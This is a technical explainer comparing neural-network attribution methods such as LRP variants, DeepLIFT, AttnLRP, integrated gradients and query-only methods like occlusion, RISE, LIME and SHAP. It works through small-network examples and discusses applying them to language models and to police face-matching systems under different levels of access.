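With ε = 1, the two shares shrink to about 9.91 and −9.90. They add up to 0.01, so about 99% of the relevance is lost. In the small network at (3, 1), the same ε gives the inputs relevance of about 2.71 and 1.28, so about a fifth of the original 5 is lost. The weakly active unit h2 loses a third of its relevance on the way to the inputs, while h1 loses an eighth. A large ε therefore favours the strongest connections. People usually use much smaller values. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), for example, uses 0.001.

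The positive-contributions rule ignores everything that lowered a unit's sum. Writing z⁺ for z if it is positive and zero otherwise:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

At (3, 1), only h1 contributes positively to the output, so it gets all 5. It received 6 from x1 and 1 from x2, so x1 gets 5·6/7 ≈ 4.29 and x2 gets 5·1/7 ≈ 0.71. x2 no longer gets credit for keeping h2 low, because h2 now receives no relevance. Under this rule, every relevance has the same sign as the output, which is the flaw Bach and colleagues criticised in the example formula.

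Both this rule and a less drastic one belong to a family that weights positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here z⁻ is the negative part of z. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the positive-contributions rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, the first step in the small network gives 10 to h1 and −5 to h2, although they contributed 7 and −2. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), these values of α and β produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". That is a poor reason to trust a heatmap, since a sharp one may still be wrong.

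Noise is a better reason to depart from the gradient, because any rule that closely follows the gradient has the same noise. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, measured the effect on an image classifier. They replaced parts of each image in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and scored each method by the gap between the two results, with a bigger gap being better. Gradient times input scored 0.80, and a version of LRP with the epsilon rule scored 2.53. Switching to the gamma rule, which boosts positive contributions but keeps the negative ones, raised the score to 6.06. In language models they saw no noise of this kind and stayed with the epsilon rule.

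Practitioners often mix rules within a network. The CLEVR-XAI researchers, for example, tried the epsilon rule in the last few layers and the positive-contributions rule in the others. A heat map labelled "LRP" could therefore come from many calculations, and an expert needs to know the rule for every layer to reproduce it. Relevance can also depend on how a network is built, even if its outputs stay the same.

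### Comparing with a reference

DeepLIFT, a related method, runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, which plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients. It then works backwards through the changes in activation between the two runs to divide up the difference between their outputs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) defines the method as requiring the attributions to add up to that difference.

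The saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows why this helps. At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so the whole output of 1 comes from the bias. The basic LRP rule gives x nothing, just as the gradient does. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 compares the two runs:

- The number going into the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2.
- The number coming out falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1.

The ReLU therefore passed on half of the change. Since x rose by 2, x gets an attribution of 2·½ = 1, which is the full rise in the output. Integrated gradients gave the same answer, but it needs gradients at many points along a path, while DeepLIFT needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The two methods can give different results in deeper networks.

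Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four security systems, including detectors of malicious apps and PDF files. Integrated gradients and LRP with the epsilon rule met their criteria best. They left out DeepLIFT because it is so similar to integrated gradients.

### Adapting the rules to transformers

The original rules suit units that add up weighted inputs, but transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain other kinds of steps. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of activations. An attention step then determines how much each token draws on the others. It multiplies two sets of activations, the queries and the keys, to get a score for each pair of tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The attention step then multiplies the weights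 by a third set of activations, the values, and adds up the results.

*AttnLRP* has a rule for each of these operations. At the softmax, it lets some relevance disappear. Even when all the scores are zero, softmax still produces equal weights, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. The rule is:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

Here xᵢ is a score, sᵢ is the resulting weight, and R′ is the relevance arriving from above. Scores of 2 and 0 produce weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 4 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first score gets 2·(4 − 0.88·4) ≈ 0.95 and the second gets 0. The remaining 3.05 stays at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues report that most earlier attempts to enforce strict conservation at the softmax could cause numerical instability.

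When a network multiplies two activations, relevance propagation gives each half of the product's relevance. Suppose an attention weight of 0.9 and a value of 10 give a product of 9, which has a relevance of 9. Gradient times input would credit each factor with 9, which doubles the total to 18. The halving rule gives each 4.5. This is also each factor's Shapley value, because the product is zero if either factor is set to zero.

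Transformers also repeatedly normalise a token's activations, dividing them by a measure of their overall size. Doubling all the activations therefore barely changes the result, so gradient times input gives scores that add up to nearly zero. The same problem arose with cosine similarity in face matching, and the remedy is again to treat the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. Each activation's relevance then passes straight back through the normalisation step.

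*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons why gradients explain transformers badly. Its method treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance can reach the input through the values, which carry the content, but not through the queries and keys, which determine where that content comes from.

Achtibat and colleagues tested what the extra rules add. On Llama 2, an open-weight language model, their method scored 10.93 for faithfulness when explaining next-word predictions in Wikipedia articles. The 2022 method scored 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. In a question-answering test with Mixtral, the token their method ranked most relevant was inside the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2022 method. The image classifier gained much less from the attention rules. When both methods used the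 gamma rule, theirs scored 6.19 and the 2022 method 6.06.

The method also assigns relevance scores to units inside the network. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic". The researchers found a relevant unit that responds to text about cold places. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a unit linked to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This is better evidence than a plausible heat map, because changing the units changed the output.

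Transformers need extra information about the order of the tokens, called a positional encoding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore this encoding and so violate conservation.

### Running the rules in ordinary software

Software for training neural networks, such as PyTorch, already computes gradients automatically. To run AttnLRP, a programmer can change a few steps of that backward pass and multiply the result by the input:

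relevance = input × modified gradient

| Operation | Ordinary backward pass | AttnLRP with the epsilon rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiply by the weights | No change |
| Activation function | Multiply by the slope | Multiply by output divided by input |
| Softmax | Apply the chain rule | No change |
| Product of two activations | Apply the chain rule to each factor | Halve both results |
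| Normalisation | Include changes in the divisor | Treat the divisor as constant |

The table leaves out ε, which is usually too small to matter. The softmax needs no change because its rule is already gradient times input for that step. A single backward pass then produces the relevance of every input token, using about as much computation as a plain gradient.

Programmers normally have to make such changes separately for each type of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a method that avoids some of this work. The method attaches a relevance rule to each operation that the software records during the forward pass, then follows the record backwards.

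### Tracing the next word

Several recent studies apply these ideas to language models. They all use models with publicly available weights, because the backward pass has to run through the model. A police force with Axon's ChatGPT-based drafting tool would need the vendor's help to apply these methods to it.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that starts from a particular next token. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and compares its final activations with these lists to score next tokens. The method takes the chosen token's list and carries it backwards through the layers. At each layer, it calculates which pattern of activations would count towards that token, while holding the model's activations fixed. To get an input token's attribution, it multiplies the token's embedding entry by entry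 with the pattern that arrives at the input and adds up the products.

In an attention step, the values get half the credit, and the queries and keys get a quarter each. Applying AttnLRP's halving rule twice gives the same shares. Jantsch and colleagues also take their treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP.

They tested the method on Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Mistral and GPT-2 Large. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters. One test deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured the probability that remained for the correct answer. Another kept only those tokens. The difference between the two results gives a total score, where higher is better. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the totals were:

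| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a text | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Average attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |

The new method's lead is small when the answer is in one short passage and large for film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The main comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the most obvious competitor, so the results don't show how much the new method improves on it.

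Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with activation patching, which overwrites one internal component at a time and reruns the model. Of 1,024 attention heads, the parts of a model that each carry out their own attention step, 14 ranked in the top 20 under both methods. On the question-answering texts, their method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for patching.

Conservation holds only loosely. The softmax steps absorb about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer, and these losses accumulate. At the input, the average normalised error was 0.73, where zero would mean that the attributions add up to the output score. Gradient times input did worse, at 1.01. The scores can still rank words by importance, but they can't be read as percentages of the output.

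### Why one word and not another?

If a drafted report contains a wrong word, an investigator will want to know why the model produced it instead of the right one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) addresses this kind of question by applying AttnLRP to the difference between the two tokens' scores.

Researchers collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and tasks where the model acts as an agent. In each failure, they looked for the first wrong token, which the model had to have clearly preferred, and for a replacement that would have prevented the failure. About a fifth of the failures met these conditions, so the findings cover only mistakes that can be traced to a single token.

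In one case, the instructions forbade commas, but the model used one. The word "commas" in the instructions did not count against writing a comma in the smallest model, but it clearly did in a larger one. For most of the usable failures outside mathematics, the researchers could see a cause like this in the heat map. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained. For example, one model gave the approximate value of 1.0175²⁰ as 1.40 instead of 1.41, and no word in the prompt accounts for the arithmetic mistake.

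People must use judgement to decide whether a heat map reveals the cause of a mistake, and those who already know the mistake may find a reason too easily. The researchers therefore also hid the highest-scoring tokens from the model, and hiding about two on average was enough to reverse its preference for the wrong token. They also followed some failures through the training of another open model, Olmo 3, and found that the attributions shifted as the mistakes became less likely.

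In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) tested the link between relevance and behaviour more directly. They studied open models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and found that mistakes often came with low relevance for the image and high relevance for the text. They then adjusted the keys and values while the model was answering, to shift relevance towards the image. LLaVA's average accuracy on questions about whether an object was present rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, which suggests that relevance is connected to how the model reaches its answers.

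### Influence through earlier words

A language model reads its own earlier words before it writes the next one, so the prompt can affect a word indirectly, through the words before it. Adding up separate attributions to the prompt misses this. Suppose a drafting tool writes two words based on transcript words A and B. The first depends 80% on A and 20% on B. The second depends 60% on the first written word, 10% on A and 30% on B.

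Counting only direct influence, B matters three times as much as A for the second word. But the first written word passes on influence of its own:

A: 0.1 + 0.6·0.8 = 0.58

B: 0.3 + 0.6·0.2 = 0.42

A now matters more. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses this calculation to extend existing attribution methods. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this improved the methods' scores in tests that required several steps of reasoning, with average gains of up to 40%. The calculation requires positive shares that add up to 1, so it discards all evidence against a word. In a police report, that could hide a statement in the transcript that should have made the model write something else.

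### Learning which components matter

A single backward pass can misjudge the effect of changing a component. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) proposes learning the scores through repeated trials instead. The method ranks internal components, such as attention heads, using pairs of inputs that call for different answers. Each trial keeps a random number of the top-ranked components, largely replaces the activations of the rest with those from the other input, and measures how well the model still gives the original answer. Back-propagation then adjusts the ranking. The paper proves that a single trial would, on average, give a form of integrated gradients, so the improvement over that method comes from continuing to learn.

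The researchers tested GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, all of which have open weights. The method ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaderboard with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It also beat AttnLRP in the researchers' own comparison.

The benchmark score compares the right answer's lead over the wrong one in two cases: when only the selected components work normally, and when the full model does. A score of 1 would mean the leads are the same, so a much higher score means that the selected components exaggerate the model's preference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the score and add a measure that rewards small selections that still give the right answer. On that measure, their method either beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component.

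The ranking is also learned from many examples of a task. It can show which parts of a model generally handle subtraction, for example, but not why the model wrote a particular sentence in a report.

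## Which methods need the internal parameters, and why?

The gradient and relevance methods all send a signal back through the network, which in practice requires its weights. For gradients, though, the weights mainly save time. Someone who could only run the small network could find that its gradient at (3, 1) is (1, 2) by changing x1 and x2 slightly and watching the output. Most relevance scores also depend on how the network calculates its output. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different relevance scores, so no number of queries can determine these scores.

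### What each method uses

| Method | What it uses | Least access that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Gradients at the input | An interface that returns gradients; output scores allow an estimate |
| Guided back-propagation | Weights of every layer and the state of every gate | White-box access |
| LRP, AttnLRP | Weights and activations of every layer | White-box access |
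| DeepLIFT | Weights and activations of every layer, for the input and a reference | White-box access |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at one chosen layer | An interface that returns both |
| Occlusion, RISE, CorrRISE | Output scores | Black-box access with scores |
| LIME, SHAP | Output scores, or only final decisions | Black-box access |

LRP needs both weights and activations because it uses their products to divide relevance. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes such methods as building the model's internal structure into the explanation. Grad-CAM needs much less, and a vendor could support it by releasing one layer's activations and gradients for each image.

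LIME and SHAP are perturbation methods that fit a weighted sum to the model's answers for altered copies of the input and use the weights as attributions. They can work with bare decisions, such as "match" or "no match", but only if some of the copies change the decision. Warnecke and colleagues tested this on a detector of malicious Android apps. At least 5% of the altered copies changed the decision for only 31% of the harmless apps, and most of the explanations for the other harmless apps were useless.

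### Why one backward pass is cheap

Running the small network forward takes six multiplications, one for each weight. The backward pass produces both derivatives at once and also takes six multiplications, two to send signals to h1 and h2 and four to send them on to the inputs. In large networks, a backward pass also takes roughly as much work as a forward pass, however many inputs there are. Changing each input separately would take 150,528 extra forward passes for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

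Warnecke and colleagues timed several methods on another Android malware detector, whose inputs have up to 520,000 parts. On an ordinary server processor, a gradient took 0.011 seconds per app on average and LRP took 0.013. Integrated gradients with 64 steps took 0.69 seconds, and LIME took 0.74. SHAP took 4.5 seconds, and LEMNA, another perturbation method, took more than 11 minutes. The figures for the perturbation methods exclude the time to create the altered copies and run the detector on them.

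This speed depends on having the weights and activations in memory. Software such as PyTorch stores what it needs for gradients during the forward pass, but relevance propagation can require more. When a network adds 3 and 1, the slope for each number is 1 whatever the numbers are, so the software doesn't keep them. A rule that divides a relevance of 8 in proportion to the two numbers needs both of them to assign 6 to the 3 and 2 to the 1. The method in *Always Keep Your Promises* leaves a placeholder at such a step, continues backwards until it reaches a stored value, and recalculates the missing numbers from there. The computing resources it needs still grow no faster than those for ordinary back-propagation.

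### Two networks that always agree

Suppose someone adds two hidden units to the small network:

h3 = ReLU(x2)

h4 = ReLU(x2)

y = h1 − h2 + h3 − h4

The new units are always equal, so they cancel and the output stays the same for every input. The gradient at (3, 1) also stays the same, because the path through h3 adds 1 to the derivative for x2 and the path through h4 subtracts 1.

The positive-contributions rule gives a new result. Originally, h1 was the only unit that raised the output, so it received all 5 of the relevance. Now h1 contributes 7 and h3 contributes 1, so h1 gets 5·7/8 = 4.375 and h3 gets 0.625. Six sevenths of h1's relevance goes to x1 and one seventh to x2, while all of h3's goes to x2:

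x1: 4.375·6/7 = 3.75

x2: 4.375·1/7 + 0.625 = 1.25

The original network gave 4.29 and 0.71.

A procedure for computing these scores from queries alone would get the same answers from both networks, no matter how many queries it made or how it chose them. It would therefore have no basis for giving the two networks different scores, even though their correct scores differ. An outsider who knew that the network had exactly two hidden units could rule out the larger version, but that is already information about the internals.

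The difference can be arbitrarily large. If the output weights of h3 and h4 are +23 and −23, h3 and h4 still cancel, but x1 gets a relevance of 1 and x2 gets 4. This reverses the ranking of the inputs without changing what the network does.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele did much the same to VGG19, a well-known image classifier, in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). They showed it composites of four pictures and arranged the connections so that a given output depended on only one of the four. They then added a layer with two extra units, one collecting activations from the other three pictures with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. The outputs did not change, but the positive-contributions rule moved almost all the relevance to the pictures that could not affect the result.

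The extra units in the small network affect some methods and leave others alone:

| Method | Original network | With h3 and h4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP rule | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Positive-contributions rule | (4.29, 0.71) | (3.75, 1.25) |
| Gamma rule with γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (3.69, 1.31) |
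| Guided back-propagation | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |

The example shows that guided back-propagation depends on how a network is constructed. The guided rule lets the positive signal through h3 and blocks the negative one through h4, so the two no longer cancel. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022), however, lists guided back-propagation among the methods that don't depend on a network's construction.

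The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before it divides the relevance. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that at γ = 0 the rule gives the same result as gradient times input in ReLU networks. Raising γ makes the heat maps less noisy, but computing them then requires the internal parameters. With only query access, a police force can hope to estimate just the noisier heat maps produced at γ = 0.

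### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues named implementation invariance in 2017. An attribution method has this property if it always gives identical attributions for two networks with identical outputs on every input. Gradients have it, and so does integrated gradients, because it only adds up gradients.

DeepLIFT lacks it, as a pair of networks from the same paper shows:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

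g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks, f and g, always give the same output. At (3, 1) it is 1, and at the reference (0, 0) it is 0. In f, the number entering the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1 between the reference and the input, while the output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to give attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, an earlier ReLU has already reduced x1's contribution from 3 to 2. The number entering the last ReLU rises from 0 to 1, all of which reaches the output, so the attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The chain rule guarantees that slopes combine to the same total however a programmer divides up the calculation, but it doesn't guarantee this for the larger changes that DeepLIFT compares.

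Newer rules for transformers have the same weakness. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. AttnLRP's halving rule gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first.

You et al. also built two small attention networks for recognising handwritten digits, with the same weights but a different order of multiplication. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement. For integrated gradients, the correlation was 1. The networks had no softmax step. Ordinary transformers have one, which prevents this reordering, so the result doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

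### A defect, or information about the mechanism?

Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a defect if a method can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and that definition doesn't involve hidden units. Many networks also have more units than they need, so training from different initial weights can produce networks that compute the same function with different final weights. If a vendor retrained its face-matching software and every score stayed the same, it would be odd for the explanation of an old match to change.

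One can also argue that the networks work differently and that an explanation should reflect this. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defends attribution methods on similar grounds against a common criticism. Critics replace a few words in a sentence, find that the attributions change but the model's answer doesn't, and conclude that the method is unreliable. Ju and colleagues respond that the model may have reached the same answer in a different way.

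To test this, they used a model that first selects about a fifth of the words in a film review and then classifies the review from those words alone, so they could see which words it used. They swapped about 10% of the words for others with similar meanings, looking for swaps that changed the selection but not the answer. For 32% of the reviews, they found a version in which the model used none of the same words.

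Giving two sentences the same label is much weaker agreement than giving the same output on every possible input, but part of the argument still applies. In the enlarged network, h3 sends a 1 to the output, and deleting h4 would raise the output from 5 to 6. An engineer repairing or shrinking the network would need to know this, but someone asking which parts of a photograph produced a match would not, because h3 and h4 together never affect the score. Sundararajan and colleagues have the better argument on that question.

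Pahde and colleagues offer a partial remedy called canonisation, rewriting a network in a standard form before explaining it. Many image networks contain a step called BatchNorm, which after training only multiplies and shifts values by fixed amounts. A programmer can merge it into a neighbouring layer without changing any output. This generally improved explanations for the networks they tested, although how much depended on the measure of quality. In the small network, the equivalent would be deleting h3 and h4. But finding the redundant units requires the weights, and real networks may contain redundancy that no standard procedure covers.

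Invariance also doesn't make an attribution accurate. You et al. compared attributions with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much removing one input changes the output. In the digit networks, the correlation was −0.37 for integrated gradients and close to zero for AttnLRP. In a language model that classified film reviews, the methods that use the internals did better, with correlations of 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the 2022 method that holds attention weights constant, compared with −0.05 for integrated gradients.

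Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard, though, because its scores can add up to more than the output. If a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4, setting any one input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0. Each input therefore scores 24, and the scores add up to 72.

### Source code, weights, programs and interfaces

People who ask for "white-box access" may mean different things. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for access to a model's inner workings and puts code, documentation and data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) reserves the term for access to both the internals and the training data, and calls access to the internals alone "grey-box", although Charnock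 and colleagues would call that white-box. Anyone who negotiates access should therefore list the items they want.

**Source code without weights.** The code for the small network might specify two ReLU units and a weighted sum, but the numbers 2, 1, 1 and −1 come from training, and programmers usually store them in a separate file. Without that file the program cannot produce the output of 5, so none of the methods in the first table will run. The code can still show how the software prepares images, applies the threshold and sorts candidates. If a court orders a company to disclose its source code, an expert may be unable to calculate any attributions unless the order also covers the weights file. Idé and Abe add that a model can remain a black box to someone who has the code but doesn't fully understand the algorithm.

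With the weights and a description of how the layers connect, an expert can run every method in the table, but also needs to know how the software prepares the image. Face-matching software typically finds the face, crops and straightens the image, and rescales its brightness before the network receives it. An expert who has to guess these steps may end up explaining a different calculation from the one the software made. Suppose the software halves every value, so that an image of (6, 2) enters the small network as (3, 1) and gets a score of 5. An expert who didn't know this would enter (6, 2) and get 10. If the force had recorded the original score, comparing the two would expose the mistake.

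If the vendor supplies **a compiled program that runs locally**, the weights are on the force's own computer, but in a form meant for the machine, and the vendor may have encrypted them. Users can only submit images and read results. This is black-box access, which is enough for perturbation methods. Warnecke and colleagues recommend black-box methods for outside tests of proprietary systems because testers then don't have to reverse-engineer the parameters. Unlike with a remote service, the force can run as many queries as its hardware allows, and the software stays the same until someone installs an update.

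A vendor can keep the weights and offer an interface that returns the gradient for each input. This is enough for gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, although integrated gradients may need hundreds of calls. For a face match, the interface would also have to accept a starting signal for the backward pass. A police force could calculate that signal from the two face templates if it can export them.

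Such an interface doesn't support LRP, DeepLIFT or guided back-propagation. The gradient (1, 2) is the same whether or not h3 and h4 exist, so the vendor would have to run those rules itself and return the finished scores.

Gradients also reveal something about the weights. The small network's gradient is (1, 2) at the input (3, 1), where h2 is on, and (2, 1) at (1, 3), where h2 is off. The difference, (−1, 1), is h2's input weights multiplied by its output weight. A vendor that wants to keep its weights secret therefore has a reason to limit the number of calls.

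### What lies outside the network

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. A query to a complete face-search system passes through the preprocessing, the network, the threshold and the database search. Back-propagation normally covers only the network, even when the auditor has full access to its weights.

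Preprocessing can remove or disguise information before the network receives it. Warnecke and colleagues found an example in VulDeePecker, a tool that looks for security flaws in program code. It cuts each piece of code to 50 tokens and replaces names and numbers with placeholders. In one case, the flaw was copying 100 characters into a space for 50. The heat map highlighted the placeholders for the two sizes, so an analyst could easily conclude that the network had compared 50 with 100, even though it never received those numbers.

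Similarly, a heat map of a cropped face cannot score the clothing or background that the software cut away. If the software picked the wrong face from a crowd, the map would show which parts of that face contributed to the match but would not reveal the earlier mistake.

If a pair of photographs scores 0.65, raising the match threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the result from a match to a non-match, but the gradient of the score stays the same. Some methods for explaining face recognition, such as FGGB, include the threshold in their calculation, but their results don't show why someone set it at 0.6.

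A heat map also leaves out the rest of the database. If someone deletes the top candidate's photograph, the second candidate moves to first place with the same score and heat map. To explain why an officer saw that person's face first, a force needs a record of who was in the database at the time of the search. It can keep that record, along with the threshold, without knowing the network's weights.

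## How much can be recovered from queries alone?

Anyone who can submit inputs and read scores can measure a gradient by changing one input value at a time. The small network gives these outputs:

f(3, 1) = 5

f(3.1, 1) = 5.1

f(3, 1.1) = 5.2

Raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, a rate of 1. Raising x2 by 0.1 raises it by 0.2, a rate of 2. Three queries therefore recover the gradient (1, 2) without access to the weights. This technique, called finite differences, takes one query for the original input and one more for each input value, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,529 queries.

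The size of the change matters too. If the system rounded its scores to whole numbers, all three answers would be 5. Larger changes show up despite the rounding but may close a gate. Raising x2 from 1 to 4 raises the output to 10, a rate of only 1.67 per unit of x2, because h2 switches off along the way.

Many systems report only a decision. If the network reports "match" for every score above 4, all three queries return "match", and the tester learns nothing from them. The tester can still learn from changes big enough to flip the answer to "no match", which happens when x1 falls from 3 to 2, or when x2 falls from 1 to 0.5. Flipping the answer takes half as large a change in x2, so the output is twice as sensitive to x2. But finding each flipping point takes a series of queries, and changing one pixel of a photograph will hardly ever flip the decision.

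### Covering parts of the input

Practical methods need fewer queries because they change many pixels at once. **Occlusion** covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the same photograph needs only 197 queries. In the small network, setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 1, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it to 3, so the attributions are 4 and 2. These add up to 6, more than the output of 5, because each input contributes more when the other is present.

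**RISE** hides random parts of the image. It generates small random masks, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image, and runs the model on each masked copy. A pixel's attribution is roughly the average score of the copies that show it:

Sᵢ = (1/(n·p)) · Σₖ mₖᵢ · f(x masked by mₖ)

Here n is the number of masks, p is the average share of the image they leave visible, and mₖᵢ is 1 if mask k shows pixel i and 0 otherwise. The small network has four possible masks. The output is 5 with both inputs visible, 3 with only x1, 1 with only x2 and 0 with neither. x1 therefore gets a score of (5 + 3)/2 = 4 and x2 gets (5 + 1)/2 = 3. A third input with no effect would get 2.25, the average of the four outputs. RISE scores can therefore rank pixels, but a positive score doesn't show that a pixel affected the output.

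**LIME** first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions. It switches regions on and off at random, then finds the weighted sum g that best predicts the model's answers, by minimising:

Σₖ πₖ · (f(copy k) − g(copy k))²

The factor πₖ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. If πₖ halves for every input switched off, LIME attributes about 3.67 to x1 and about 1.67 to x2.

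**SHAP**, in its query-only form, runs the same kind of regression but chooses the factors so that the result is the Shapley value. Switching on x1 adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so x1 gets the average, 3.5. Switching on x2 adds 1 or 2, so x2 gets 1.5. An exact calculation for 196 patches would need about 10⁵⁹ combinations, so the software tests only a sample of them.

| Method at (3, 1) | x1 | x2 |
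|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 2 |
| RISE | 4 | 3 |
| LIME | 3.67 | 1.67 |
| SHAP | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 2 |

These figures contain no sampling error. The methods disagree because they measure different things, and more queries would not bring them together.

All the calculations except finite differences also use zero for a missing input. Another common way to calculate Shapley values is to average over typical inputs, which is why Idé and Abe list them among the methods that need the training data. A police force rarely has the vendor's training data. It could use its own photographs instead, but the attributions would then depend partly on which photographs it chose.

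### Estimating gradients from random changes

Gradients can also be estimated by changing every input at once. Suppose each query moves both inputs of the small network by 0.1, either up or down:

f(3.1, 1.1) = 5.3

f(3.1, 0.9) = 4.9

f(2.9, 1.1) = 5.1

f(2.9, 0.9) = 4.7

The output averages 5.1 when x1 moves up and 4.9 when it moves down. That is a difference of 0.2 over a distance of 0.2, or a rate of 1. For x2, the averages are 5.2 and 4.8, a rate of 2. Every query provides information about both inputs. With two inputs this doesn't reduce the number of queries needed, but for a photograph a few thousand queries can give a rough estimate for every pixel. The estimate is noisy because the effects of the other pixels get mixed in, and halving the noise takes about four times as many queries.

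GEEX, the 2024 method by Cai and Wunder, applies this idea to integrated gradients. Each query takes a random point on the path from the baseline to the image and adds random noise ε of variance σ² to every pixel. GEEX multiplies the resulting score by ε/σ², averages over all queries, and multiplies the average by the image's difference from the baseline. Cai and Wunder used 5,000 queries per image, even for colour images with 268,203 values. For these images they made neighbouring pixels change together, which reveals the effect of small patterns but makes the gradient estimate less accurate.

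They tested the methods by deleting pixels in order of attribution and measuring the average relative fall in the network's confidence, so higher scores are better. They replaced the deleted pixels with the baseline in one version of the test and with random values in another.

| Method | Handwritten digits, baseline | Clothing, baseline | ImageNet photographs, baseline | ImageNet photographs, random values |
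|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

On the 784-pixel images of digits and clothing, queries worked as well as full access. On photographs, GEEX did clearly worse than integrated gradients when deleted pixels were replaced with the baseline. The gap nearly closed when they were replaced with random values, but that version of the test distinguishes good maps from bad ones less well, since even deleting pixels in random order scores 0.743.

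Access to the weights didn't guarantee a good result either. SmoothGrad, which uses the network's true gradients, scored only 0.378 on photographs in the baseline version, worse than random order and less than half of GEEX's score. In that test, handling saturation mattered more than having the weights.

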